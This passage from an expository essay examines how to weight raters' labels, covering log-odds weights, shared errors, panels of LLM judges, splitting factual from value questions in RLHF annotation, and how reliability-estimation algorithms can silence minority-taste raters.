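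Halpern and colleagues also tried the rules on state polls from the 2016 US presidential election. They treated each poll as a vote on whether a candidate would do better than the average of all that candidate's polls in the state. Newer polls ranked higher. The table gives the percentage of states that each rule got right, counting a tie as half right.

| Polls used | Candidate | Simple majority | One vote each for the top two thirds | Latest poll alone |
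|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Clinton | 74.5% | 86.3% | 78.4% |
| All | Trump | 82.4% | 90.2% | 90.2% |
| All | Johnson | 51.0% | 79.6% | 55.1% |
| Since 1 October | Clinton | 88.2% | 86.3% | 78.4% |
| Since 1 October | Trump | 92.2% | 92.2% | 90.2% |
| Since 1 October | Johnson | 77.6% | 71.4% | 55.1% |

Simple majority did badly when all the polls were included, but at least as well as the other two rules once the old polls were removed. Differences of a few points mean little, because there are only about fifty states and their polls shared many errors. Still, leaving out the worst sources seems to have mattered more than weighting the rest.

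Rough weights can also work well if they put raters in the right order. In an example from *Who Reviews The Reviewers?* (Abramowitz, Lev and Mattei, 2025), three raters are right 60% of the time, a fourth 70% and a fifth 90%. The best rule lets the fifth decide alone and is right 90% of the time, while simple majority is right 82% of the time. Suppose a supervisor who is right only 60% of the time estimates each rater's competence by how often they agree with her. Her estimates run from 52% to 58%, much too close together, yet weights based on them give the right answer 89.8% of the time. The example assumes that she knows the exact rates of agreement, so her estimates are always in the right order. If she estimated those rates from ten test questions, the order would often be wrong.

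How much accuracy weighting can add depends on how widely raters' competences vary. *Distributed Weighting of Experts* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2022) cites simulations by Eyal Baharad and others in which competences followed a truncated bell curve. The best weights did not do much better than equal ones, and the difference depended on the curve's spread. Abramowitz and Mattei add that simple majority is no longer a good substitute for the best weights when some raters are right less than half the time.

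### When raters share errors

Even if a long test measures each rater's competence accurately, the log-odds rule can still assign the wrong weights, because it also assumes that raters err independently. Shapley and Grofman imagine three raters of whom exactly one is certain to be wrong on each question, though nobody knows which. The other two are each right 90% of the time. Each rater's overall competence is therefore 60%, so the log-odds weights are equal and the group follows the majority, which is right 81% of the time. But if all three agree, they must be wrong, so a rule that follows two-to-one majorities and rejects unanimous verdicts is right 82% of the time.

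If the other two are right only 75% of the time, each rater's competence is 50%, so the log-odds weights are all zero, as if the labels were worthless. But simple majority is right 56% of the time, and the rule that rejects unanimous verdicts is right 62.5% of the time.

In their second example, nine raters, each with 60% competence, are split into three districts that each work like the first group. A simple majority of the nine is right 88.6% of the time. If each district takes its own majority vote and the majority of districts decides, the result is right 90.5% of the time. No set of weights for the nine individuals does as well. For real groups, they suggest dividing raters into blocs with similar errors, finding the best rule within each bloc, and then giving each bloc a log-odds weight as if it were one rater.

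Raters make the same mistakes more often than opposite ones. Suppose two raters who are each right 70% of the time always agree, and a third, who is right 80% of the time, judges independently. If votes are weighted by the log-odds of being right, the pair's combined weight is 1.69 and the third rater's is 1.39. The group therefore follows the pair and is right 70% of the time, when it would be right 80% of the time if it followed the third rater. The group also follows the pair under simple majority.

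Equal weights can also be far worse when raters share errors. If Ana, Ben and Chloe, who are each right 60% of the time, all rely on the same leaflet and always give the same label, a simple majority of the five raters is also right 60% of the time. The log-odds rule would still be right 91.8% of the time, because Dev and Eva together outweigh the other three whenever the two agree. Shared errors are a reason to distrust the log-odds formula, but whether equal weights do better depends on who shares errors with whom.

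Statisticians often summarize the problem as an effective number of raters,

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the average correlation between two raters' errors. If $\rho$ is 0.2, ten raters are worth about 3.6 independent ones, and no number of raters is worth more than five. The formula describes how precise an average of the raters is. It does not predict how often their majority is right.

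### Evidence from experts and forecasters

The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method of weighting experts by performance for subjects such as nuclear safety. Experts give ranges for unknown quantities and for test quantities whose true values the analysts know. An expert gets a high weight if her ranges are narrow and contain the true values about as often as she said they would. In a 2017 paper, Abigail Colson and Cooke examined 33 studies that used the method. Performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of them when the same questions served both to set the weights and to judge the results.

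That comparison favors the performance weights, so the weights were also set on 80% of the test questions and the results judged on the rest. Performance weights still scored higher in 26 of the 33 studies, on a measure that multiplies statistical accuracy by narrowness. But they did so because their ranges were narrower, and the equally weighted ranges were more statistically accurate. A label that is only A or B has no range to narrow, so these 26 results are weaker evidence about raters than they appear.

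In 2004, James Stock and Mark Watson combined forecasts of economic growth in seven countries, using up to 73 predictors per country. The most successful combinations, such as the plain average, responded least to how well each forecast had recently done. Stock and Watson called this the forecast combination puzzle, because in theory weights based on past errors should do better. Jeremy Smith and Kenneth Wallis argued in 2009 that errors in estimating the weights explain the puzzle.

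Equal weights can be more accurate than weights estimated from a short record. Suppose two forecasters make independent errors, and the second forecaster's squared errors are 50% larger on average. The best weights are 60% and 40%, which reduce the expected squared error by only 4% compared with a plain average. An economist who estimates the weights from past errors needs about 23 earlier forecasts to match the plain average. For quarterly forecasts that takes almost six years, during which the forecasters' relative skill may change.

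In *The Wisdom of Select Crowds* (2014), Albert Mannes, Jack Soll and Richard Larrick proposed a compromise between following the best person and averaging everyone, which is to rank people by their recent record and take a plain average of the top five. In simulations and 90 existing data sets, this was accurate across a wide range of settings, while each of the other two methods did well in some and badly in others. The recent record only determines who is in the group, so someone who gets in through a lucky score has no more weight than the other four members. *Online Mixture of Experts* has a similar result for independent raters with one vote each, where the most accurate committee comes from the top of the ranking.

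In 2015, David Budescu and Eva Chen weighted people by their contribution, meaning how much worse the group's forecast becomes without them. They dropped everyone whose contribution was negative. Among 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events, forecasts weighted this way were more accurate than both the plain average and forecasts weighted by each person's own accuracy. Weighting by contribution partly accounts for shared errors, since a good forecaster who only repeats what the others say adds little. But it requires a long record of forecasts with known outcomes, which Budescu and Chen had.

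People who treat each other as equals can lose accuracy, even when they have plenty of evidence that their skills differ. In 2015, Ali Mahmoodi and others published experiments in which pairs of people in Denmark, Iran and China made visual judgments together. Participants gave nearly equal weight to their own and their partner's opinions, whatever the difference in skill, even when the experimenters told them how well each had done or paid them for joint accuracy. This *equality bias* reduced accuracy most when the difference in skill was large. For example, suppose two people give only labels and toss a coin whenever they disagree. If one is right 90% of the time and the other 60%, their joint answers are right 75% of the time, which is 15 percentage points lower than if they had followed the better partner. If they are right 75% and 70% of the time, the loss is only 2.5 points.

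### Panels of AI judges

AI developers increasingly use language models as raters and can test them on hundreds or thousands of questions at little cost. This makes the models' competence much easier to estimate, but the models share many errors.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on 1,000 items from each of four data sets. In three of the data sets, the models judged how statements relate to each other, and the majority answer of 100 human annotators counted as correct. In the fourth, RewardBench, they picked the better of two responses. On the first data set, the average error correlation was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas nine independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Choosing models from different developers did not solve the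 problem, since the most strongly correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Weighting the judges by accuracy raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2% on the first data set and made no difference on the other three. The best single judge beat the panel on those three, scoring 95.5% against the panel's 92.7% on RewardBench. Kohli attributes the weights' failure to correlation, but the judges' accuracies on the first data set were also too similar, at 64% to 72%, for weighting to change much. On a question with two options, log-odds weights for these judges would overrule a majority only when the four best judges oppose the five worst.

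Weights helped more in larger and more varied panels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) measured each judge's competence on half of the items and tested the rules on the other half, across 100 random splits.

| Rule | JudgeBench (38 judges, 350 pairs) | RewardBench (104 judges, 2,985 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 70.4% | 90.2% |
| Log-odds weights, all judges | 73.9% | 93.6% |
| Log-odds weights, best three | 80.3% | 95.7% |
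| Log-odds weights, best ten | 78.5% | 95.8% |

Log-odds weighting gained about 3.5 points over simple majority, but dropping most of the judges gained more. If errors were independent and the competences well measured, dropping judges could not help. The weaker judges probably repeated each other's mistakes, and the weighting counted each repetition as new evidence. The resulting probabilities were also badly overconfident. On JudgeBench, their average log loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, was 1.23, while giving every answer a 50% chance would score 0.69.

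Li nevertheless recommends keeping all the judges, because the full panel had the lowest log loss after a further step that rescales its probabilities. That result is hard to accept, because the reported loss of 0.016 on JudgeBench would require the panel to favor the right answer on at least 97% of pairs after rescaling, up from only 74% in the original votes. Rescaling could hardly produce such a gain unless the data listed the correct answer in the same position for nearly every pair. The accuracy figures in the table do not depend on this step.

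More accurate judges can make more correlated errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) compared small open-weight models with GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. On 400 RewardBench pairs, five small models were right 66% of the time on average, with an error correlation of 0.20. The three stronger models averaged 92%, with a correlation of 0.56, so together they provided only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. The average correlation between strong and small models was just 0.07.

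This can make weak judges useful. Hossain and colleagues added the five small models to a panel of six strong ones and gave all eleven equal votes. Accuracy rose from 90.0% to 91.5% on RewardBench, and from 67.3% to 71.3% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons. Part of the gain may come from having an odd number of judges, because six can tie and a tie counted as a wrong answer. The three strong models from different companies, voting by themselves, beat the panel of eleven on RewardBench, with 93.3%, but did worse on PKU-SafeRLHF, with 68.0%.

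Other recent studies found little benefit from panels of similar judges. The best three-judge jury in *SLMJury (2026)* scored 89.61%, only 0.06 points above its best single judge. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges (2026)* reports that the median of several judges did not reliably beat the most accurate judge on any of seven panels. Asking one model repeatedly is even less useful. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement (2026)* reports error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between repeated judgments by Qwen3 models. Weighting can still help when models complement each other. In *Best-of-∞ (2025)*, where models answered questions instead of judging answers, an ensemble with weights learned from a small number of known answers could beat the best single model.

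A developer could try to learn the pattern of shared errors as well as each judge's competence. In principle this requires a table that estimates the right answer separately for every pattern of labels, and seven judges with two options can produce 128 patterns. Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026), in *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, compared such tables with simpler models that combine the judges' scores or reliabilities. Across four benchmarks and tests of several sizes, the simpler models had lower error in 16 of 20 comparisons, and 11 of those differences were statistically clear. The tables had lower error on artificial data in which the answer depended on a combination of six judges, but only when there were enough test questions with known answers to cover the patterns. Correcting fully for shared errors therefore takes even more test questions than measuring competence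 does.

### When weighting pays

Large differences in skill make weights more valuable and easier to estimate. For Ana, Ben, Chloe, Dev and Eva, the best weights add about five percentage points of accuracy, and with about 15 test questions per rater, the expected gap between a 90% rater and a 60% rater is twice its standard error. In a group with accuracies of 70%, 65%, 60%, 60% and 60%, the best weights add only about half a percentage point, and separating a 70% rater from a 60% rater to the same standard takes about 180 questions each.

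The employer of the second group should probably buy more labels instead. Adding two raters who are each 60% accurate, and giving all seven equal votes, would raise the group's accuracy from 73.4% to 75.1%, a larger gain than perfect weights could produce with the original five.

These figures assume independent errors. When errors are strongly correlated, an employer can't rely on the log-odds formula even after a long test, and should compare whole rules, including equal weighting, on questions not used to set the weights. If errors are independent, fewer than a hundred such questions would reveal the advantage of weighting in the first group, but about 5,000 would be needed in the second, where the advantage is smaller. An employer who can't detect a difference that small loses little by counting every label equally.

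## The case for separating factual from evaluative questions

A dataset of comparisons usually contains some questions like the one about the dose, some like the one about tone, and many that involve both. Using log-odds weights for the whole dataset would let Dev and Eva's skill with doses decide the tone as well, while using equal weights would make the choice of dose less accurate. A third position is that the developer should ask raters separate questions and choose the weights for each question according to why its answers matter.

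### Three roles for a rater

The fullest version of this argument comes from Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, who distinguishes three roles that raters can play:

- On the *extension* model, raters stand in for the system's designers, who don't have time to judge every case. A rater should answer as she thinks the designers would, and they can overrule her whenever they disagree.
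- On the *evidence* model, a label gives the designers a reason to change their minds, because the rater may know something they don't.
- On the *authority* model, labels give the designers a reason to act even if they remain unconvinced, much as an election result binds people who voted for the loser. Coyne doubts that a lone rater could have such authority. A group might have it if its members are a random or representative sample of the population and the designers have agreed to accept its decisions.

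In the evidence model, raters may provide evidence about a fact, such as the right dose, or about what a community believes or values. Whether an expression is offensive depends on what people in the community think of it, and a rater provides evidence about that just by belonging to the community, like a respondent in a poll. For such questions, the developer needs a representative group of raters instead of an expert one.

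Such a group may still need unequal weights. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, surveyed the raters for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, and three quarters of the 19 who replied were under 35. Suppose half of a system's users are under 35, and 80% of them accept a very informal tone, compared with 40% of older users. Overall, 60% of users accept it. In a group of raters with the same age split as those 19 people, 70% would accept it on average. Counting each older rater three times as heavily as each younger one brings the figure back to 60%. These weights give raters an unequal say so that users have an equal one, and they don't depend on which raters are more often right.

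Competence matters again if raters have to predict what other people think. Coyne allows that some people may be unusually good judges of a community's standards. If a developer asks Eva whether most users would accept a tone, a survey can show whether she was right, so she can earn a log-odds weight on that question.

Each role calls for a different way of running the project:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check labels | How to combine labels |
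|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | "Which best fits company policy?" | Compare them with the designers' labels or with each other | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | "Given what you know, is this true?" | Compare them with each other | Usually a single verdict |
| Evidence about a community | A representative sample, or good judges of its views | "Would most people find this offensive?" | Use neither comparison | Keep the percentages |
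| Authority | A random, representative sample | "Should the system be able to produce this?" | Use neither comparison | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

A check designed for one role can ruin another. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) removed the workers who agreed least with the consensus on questions with known answers, then found that ranking workers by accuracy gave very similar results. On the tone question, the same filter would remove Dev and Eva for liking warm answers.

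Coyne therefore recommends a separate pipeline for each dimension of quality, with its own raters, instructions and checks. A better voting rule at the end would not be enough, because the roles already conflict when the developer selects and instructs the raters. Coyne works through four cases:

1. *Factual accuracy.* Is the system's judgment about a medication dose correct? This calls for evidence about a fact, since the designers know no more about it than the raters do.
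2. *Offensiveness.* Is it offensive to reproduce offensive words from popular music? This calls for evidence about the community's standards.
3. *Political controversy.* Should the system take a stance on who won the 2020 US election, or refuse to answer? There is a fact about who won, but Coyne thinks that the choice between stating it and refusing needs democratic input, so this is a case for authority.
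4. *Style.* Should the system sound excited or neutral? Coyne chooses extension, perhaps with evidence about what customers like, because the company owns the system and has a reputation to protect.

The last case conflicts with giving everyone an equal say on tone. As with the dose, though, any claim to an equal say belongs to the people who live with the result, so the raters' equal votes matter only as a sample of what users want. Coyne's appeal to property rights is fairly convincing for a product people can easily replace, but weaker for a system that a health service gives to all its patients.

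### What laboratories have asked of raters

InstructGPT is Coyne's main example of extension. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. They compared each candidate's labels with their own on which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a flexible cutoff of 75% agreement on each. They also scored the candidates' own answers to sensitive prompts, and they acknowledge that they were "aligning to our preferences". The screening suits that purpose, but it could exclude a pharmacist who disagreed with the researchers about doses because she knew more than they did.

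Even the researchers' preferences may not form a single standard. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) found that their raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

At Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They kept raters who wrote varied and sophisticated conversations, rather than filtering on agreement, on the untested guess that good writers would also be good judges. They later found that raters agreed with the researchers only about 63% of the time.

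Coyne classes this project under the evidence model, on which low agreement with the designers is not a failure in itself. But the raters also often preferred answers containing links that did not work. That is a mistake however the labels are interpreted, and adding more raters won't correct it if hardly any of them click the links. Bai and colleagues did use separate datasets for helpfulness and harmlessness. Meta later went further with *Llama 2* (2023), training separate reward models for helpfulness and safety.

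In jury learning, the developer explicitly chooses whose labels count. In *Jury Learning*, Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022) trained a model to predict how each individual rater would label a new online comment. A moderator then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women divided evenly among four ethnic groups. The system repeatedly draws juries that fit the description, predicts each member's label, averages the labels within each jury and takes the median across juries. When 18 moderators of online communities designed juries for spotting toxic comments, they gave non-White people 2.9 times their representation in a large existing dataset. The moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications.

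Coyne treats jury learning as a case of raters having authority. But the only basis Coyne gives for that authority is that the raters are a representative sample, and the moderators did not have to seat one. They could choose anyone, so they kept the final say. Moderators might give extra seats to the usual targets of abuse because those people are better at recognizing it or because they have more at stake in the outcome. Moderators need to test that skill only if it is their reason for giving the extra seats.

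Laboratories have since published less about their raters. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of developers' documents, found no further information on how OpenAI selected raters for GPT-4 and later work. But OpenAI has described several projects that draw on different groups. It consulted more than 170 clinicians for *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). It recruited about 1,000 people in 19 countries for *Collective alignment* (2025) to rank answers to value-sensitive prompts by their own preferences. Their rankings agreed about 80% of the time with those of a model applying OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its systems should behave.

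OpenAI then adopted some of the changes that the rankings suggested, deferred others and set others aside. In Coyne's terms, the participants supplied evidence about the public's preferences but had no authority. OpenAI openly reported which suggestions it had not adopted, which matters because Coyne warns that a company can appear to hand responsibility to its raters while keeping control.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) argues that intelligence can often replace detailed rules in fields with objective criteria, such as mathematics, but can't settle which trade-offs to make between values. The company's models may adjust their tone to the context without being told to, but should depart from truthfulness only when explicitly instructed to.

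Developers now commonly separate automated rewards in a similar way. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes training a language model with rule-based checkers for code and logic, other models to verify answers in science and mathematics, and a preference model for tasks without checkable answers.

### A two-part rule for the fever answers

Suppose a developer applies this approach to the fever answers. The five raters first label the dose as before, and log-odds weights again give odds of 24 to 1 for B. Each rater then says whether the tone of each answer is acceptable, and these labels all count equally. Four raters accept A's brisk tone and two accept B's warm one.

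The developer still needs a rule for combining the results. One option is to multiply them. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe such a rule for GPT-5, whose reward on safety-related prompts was a helpfulness score multiplied by a safety score, both between 0 and 1. A seriously unsafe answer scores zero however helpful it is. For the fever answers, the product is:

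| Answer | Chance of right dose | Share who accept the tone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4% | 80% | 0.03 |
| B | 96% | 40% | 0.38 |
| B's dose in A's tone | 96% | 80% | 0.77 |

B scores higher than A, as it should, but an answer with B's dose and A's tone, which nobody has written, would score highest. If the raters had only picked the better answer, their labels would not have shown that each answer had something the other lacked. With separate scores, further training can push the system towards the combined answer.

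A serious weakness of the product rule is that an acceptable tone can make up for a doubtful dose. An answer with a 50% chance of having the right dose and a tone that 80% accept would score 0.40, slightly more than B. Parents would not want that trade. The developer can prevent it by setting a floor on accuracy, rejecting any answer with less than a 95% chance of having the right dose, and then picking the one with the most acceptable tone among the rest. If the floor is 99%, neither A nor B passes, and the system should tell the parent to ask a pharmacist.

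### Questions that mix fact and value

The dose and the tone are easy to tell apart, but "Which answer is more helpful?" combines many judgments. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues told raters to favour the more truthful and harmless answer in most cases. Raters could favour the other answer if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes subject such as medicine or law. A rater who chooses the less truthful answer may have missed an error or noticed it and thought it slight, but her label is the same either way. Coyne calls the result *fragmentation*, in which some labels reflect the designers' wishes, others the facts, and others the raters' own values.

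Experts also face questions that mix facts and values. The clinicians who rated ChatGPT's answers to people in distress agreed on whether an answer was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. Clinical training helps them predict how an answer will affect someone, but it gives them less special standing on how far to respect a person's wish to be left alone. *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset for safety training, reports a similar problem, in which its developers and annotators disagreed about how closely an answer's harmlessness should depend on its correctness. Harmlessness and correctness can't be completely separated in the fever medicine example, because a wrong dose is harmful because of the error itself.

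The natural reply is to split the questions further. Coyne observes that helpfulness can be divided into correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and cites evidence that labels for each aspect work better than overall ones. However, a developer can't always rebuild an overall verdict from the parts. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that people give different labels when asked a factual question than when asked whether something breaks a rule based on those same facts. A model trained on the factual labels therefore makes errors when it is used to judge violations. A developer who wants to know whether an answer breaks a rule also needs to ask raters that question.

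Splitting can also reverse a group's verdict even when everyone is honest and consistent. *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026) gives an example in which a majority of three experts accepts one claim, a majority accepts that it implies a second, and a majority rejects the second. Similarly, suppose three raters check the dose, the interval between doses and the minimum age in one of the fever answers, and each finds a different fault. Each item would pass by two votes to one, so the answer would pass even though all three raters reject it.

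The raters' overall verdict may well be the better one. If each rater is right 70% of the time, errors are independent and the priors are even, a two-to-one vote leaves each item with a 70% chance of being correct, and all three items with a $0.7^3$, or about 34%, chance of being correct together. The mistake was to turn the vote on each item into a yes or no before combining the items. A developer who multiplies the probabilities instead will reject the answer, as the raters did.

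This repair isn't available when some of the parts are matters of taste. *Expert Classification Aggregation* (2024) proves a related result about sorting objects into categories. If there are at least as many objects as categories, no rule can both respect unanimous opinions and let two people decide the classifications in their own areas of expertise. A developer who gives different people control of different questions should expect an occasional result that none of them likes.

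### Raters who answer different questions

Even a clear distinction between fact and value doesn't help if raters ignore it. The philosopher Jonathan Wolff described this problem for elections in *Democratic Voting and the Mixed-Motivation Problem* (1994). Some people vote for what benefits them and others for what they believe to be the common good, so the vote total may not measure either. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) recounts his example, and its numbers also apply to raters.

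Suppose 100 raters say which of two fever answers, A or B, is "better". Forty like A's tone and choose by tone. The other 60 like B's tone but choose by dose. In both groups, 80% believe that B has the right dose. A gets 40 votes from the first group and 12 from the second, so it wins 52 to 48. Yet 60 raters prefer B's tone, and 80 think its dose is right.

If B has the right dose, A still wins when 11 or more of the 60 raters who choose by dose are mistaken. Log-odds weights would not solve this, because a test on doses can't show which raters were thinking about doses when they answered, so a pharmacist who chose by tone would get extra weight for her taste.

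The example depends on a link between what raters like and which question they answer. If half of each group chose by tone and half by dose, A would get only 30 votes. Wolff's case may therefore be unusual, but a milder problem remains, because the votes would still mix two opinions in unknown proportions and a reward model would learn that mixture.

In *Voting and Democracy* (1995), Christiano distinguishes what voters aim at from what they ought to aim at. An election can do little to align the two, since nobody can check why people voted as they did. An employer can do more by asking about the dose and the tone separately, and in Wolff's example B then wins both votes. Raters may still mark down the dose in an answer whose tone annoys them. The developer could test for this by showing the same dose in a brisk answer to some raters and in a warm answer to others. If the two groups rate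 the dose differently, tone is still affecting how they judge it.

### Who classifies the questions and sets the exchange rate

Someone has to decide which questions are factual. A company that classifies a disputed question as factual can treat dissenting raters as mistaken, while classifying it as a matter of values lets a majority overrule people who know more. Coyne admits that the choice is in effect metaethical, and designers have no special expertise in metaethics.

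Using one scheme for everything still classifies every question as the same kind, without examining any of them. The classification also seldom changes the result. For the five raters, on the assumptions used earlier, log-odds weights and equal weights give different results on about 5% of questions about doses and 6% of questions about tone. A developer could apply both schemes and examine only the items where the results differ.

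Deciding how to trade one dimension off against another is a harder problem. Coyne leaves it open, but points out that any method that produces a single reward already makes this trade-off, whether or not anyone has stated it. In Ouyang and colleagues' study, the trade-off changed between training and evaluation. Raters put helpfulness first when they labelled the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations, because the researchers said that was what they "really care about".

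A stated rate may also differ from the real one. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that replacing a correctness checker with a preference reward model changed little when training models on mathematics problems. The paper suggests that the preference model may already respond to correctness. If so, a developer who adds a separate accuracy score to it counts accuracy twice.

Coyne proposes using the same three models to settle conflicts between values, which means deciding whether designers, people with evidence or representatives of the public should set the exchange rate. In practice, the company makes that decision. A public body could set the rate only if the company gave it that power and asked it about trade-offs. OpenAI did neither when it surveyed about 1,000 people. Participants judged each behaviour in isolation, without weighing one principle against another, so even if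 OpenAI had followed every majority, it would still have had to choose the exchange rate itself.

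## Whether an algorithm can tell error from a difference of taste

Asking about dose and tone separately helps only with data not yet collected. Many existing datasets record just which answer each rater thought better, and a developer using one can't ask the raters why. Several methods estimate each rater's reliability from such labels alone. They are useful if the raters who disagree with the rest are mistaken or careless, but they can deny a say to raters who simply want something else.

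### A reward model that weights raters

The standard reward model gives every rater the same scores. A common extension adds a number $\beta_s$ for each rater $s$:

$$P(s \text{ prefers } A \text{ to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta_s (r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey of the statistics of the field, describe $\beta$ as a measure of a rater's reliability or expertise. It is also a log-odds weight. Suppose one of the two answers is better and its score is higher by a gap $\Delta$. The odds that the rater picks it are $e^{\beta_s \Delta}$, so

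$$\log\frac{p_s}{1-p_s} = \beta_s \Delta.$$

Under the assumptions behind the log-odds rule, the best way to combine the labels is therefore a weighted majority vote with weights $\beta_s$. The gap multiplies every weight by the same amount, so it affects how confident to be in the winning answer but not which answer wins.

With a gap of 1, Eva's competence of 90% corresponds to a $\beta$ of 2.20 and Ana's 60% to 0.41. With a gap of 2, Eva picks the better answer 98.8% of the time and Ana 69.2%, but Eva's weight is 5.4 times Ana's at both gaps. GLAD, a 2009 model of labelling, has the same structure. As *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) presents it, the log-odds of a correct label equal the rater's ability multiplied by the item's easiness.

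### Estimating reliability without known answers

A developer who has no answer key can still estimate competence. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to do this for patient records when the patient's true response is unknown. Their model gives each rater a separate set of error rates for each true answer. *Error Rate Bounds and Iterative Weighted Majority Voting for Crowdsourcing* (2014) describes a simpler version, the one-coin model, in which each rater has a single competence. With two options and an even prior, it works as follows:

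1. Take the majority label on each item as a provisional right answer.
2. Estimate each rater's competence $p_j$ as the share of items on which she matches it.
3. Give her the weight $w_j = \log(p_j/(1-p_j))$, and calculate the probability that A is correct on each item $i$:

$$q_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\sum_j w_j x_{ij}}}.$$

4. Score the raters again, this time giving a label of A $q_i$ points and a label of B $1-q_i$ points. Return to step 3, and stop when the numbers no longer change.

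The procedure works well on the dose question. Suppose nobody knows that Dev and Eva are right 90% of the time and the other three 60%. Dev and Eva each match the simple majority on 85.6% of items, and Ana, Ben and Chloe each match it on 68.1%. These scores are closer together than the true accuracies because the majority is sometimes wrong and each rater's own label counts toward it. Even so, weights based on them already let Dev and Eva together outvote the other three. Scoring everyone against the weighted verdicts gives 91.0% and 62.7%. With many items, and with probabilities in place of verdicts, the estimates settle at 90% and 60% without anyone checking a medical reference.

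Shapley and Grofman mention a shortcut that amounts to the first round of this procedure. They report that, under reasonable assumptions, a rater's rate of agreement with the unweighted majority gives a very good approximation of her log-odds weight. They also describe unpublished work by Nicholas Miller, in which a hypothetical test-taker who gave a group's most common answer to each exam question scored well above the group's average.

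Miller could check the result against the exam's answer key, but the procedure itself doesn't use the key. It assumes that each item has one right answer and that raters err independently. Under those assumptions, two raters agree more often than chance only because both tend to give the right answer. But people who share a taste also agree more often than chance, so the procedure can count shared taste as accuracy.

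### Two camps

Suppose 60% of a large pool of raters belong to one camp and 40% to another. The camps want the same label on 80% of items and opposite labels on the other 20%. Every rater labels honestly and makes no mistakes. To measure reliability, a developer has the whole pool label a trial set and scores each rater against the consensus.

Members of the larger camp match the consensus every time, and members of the smaller camp match it 80% of the time. To keep the weights finite, the developer caps competence at 99%. The weights are then 4.60 for the larger camp and 1.39 for the smaller, so it takes four members of the smaller camp to outvote one member of the larger.

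Three raters drawn at random now label each new item. Under equal weights, the smaller camp wins a contested item when it has at least two of the three raters, which happens with probability

$$3(0.4)^2(0.6) + (0.4)^3 = 0.352.$$

Under the estimated weights, two members of the smaller camp have a combined weight of 2.77, which is less than 4.60. The camp wins only when all three raters belong to it, and the probability of that is $(0.4)^3$, or 6.4%. How much the camp loses depends on how often it disagrees:

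| Share of items on which the camps differ | Smaller camp's apparent competence | Its weight | Contested items it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 2.94 | 35.2% |
| 10% | 90% | 2.20 | 6.4% |
| 20% | 80% | 1.39 | 6.4% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | none, but it ties 6.4% |
| 60% | 40% | -0.41 | none |

The weight in the last row is negative, as the log-odds rule requires for a rater who is usually wrong. When all three raters belong to the smaller camp, the rule therefore reverses their verdict. On a contested item, this produces the larger camp's answer even though nobody from that camp was asked. It also produces an answer that nobody in either camp wants when the camps agree.

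The developer can get this result without a trial set. If three random raters label each item from the start, the larger camp scores 96.8% in the first round and the smaller camp 92.8%, and two members of the smaller camp still outvote one member of the larger. But each round lowers the smaller camp's share of the points, which lowers its weight in the next. After about nine rounds, one rater from the larger camp outvotes two from the smaller. The smaller camp's apparent competence ends at about 83%, and it again wins only 6.4% of contested items.

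*Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene model to real labels in which the disagreement was the information worth keeping. The model treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence and concentrated its probability on the label "unsafe". The paper does not call this a malfunction, since the algorithm is designed to recover a single answer. *Capturing Perspectives of Crowdsourced Annotators in Subjective Learning Tasks* (2023) found that models trained on combined labels were less accurate for the quarter of annotators who agreed least with the majority vote than for the rest.

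### When "correct" means what most people would choose

Shapley and Grofman propose defining the correct choice as the one an infinitely large electorate would make. By that definition, the smaller camp is wrong on every contested item, and a larger trial set would only confirm this. Its score of 80% is therefore correct, though it looks like a mistake because the camp's members were never wrong about what they wanted.

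The definition gives the weights a legitimate purpose, which is to predict the majority's choice from a few labels. With the estimated weights, a panel of three gives the larger camp's answer on 93.6% of contested items, compared with 64.8% with equal weights. The developer would need a panel of about 55 with equal votes to match the weighted panel.

However, the definition treats even a narrow majority's view as fact, so a camp's weight depends on how often it is outnumbered and not on the size of the margin. If the camps made up 51% and 49% of the pool and still differed on one item in five, the smaller camp's apparent competence would again be 80%. It would win 11.8% of contested items, down from 48.5% under equal weights.

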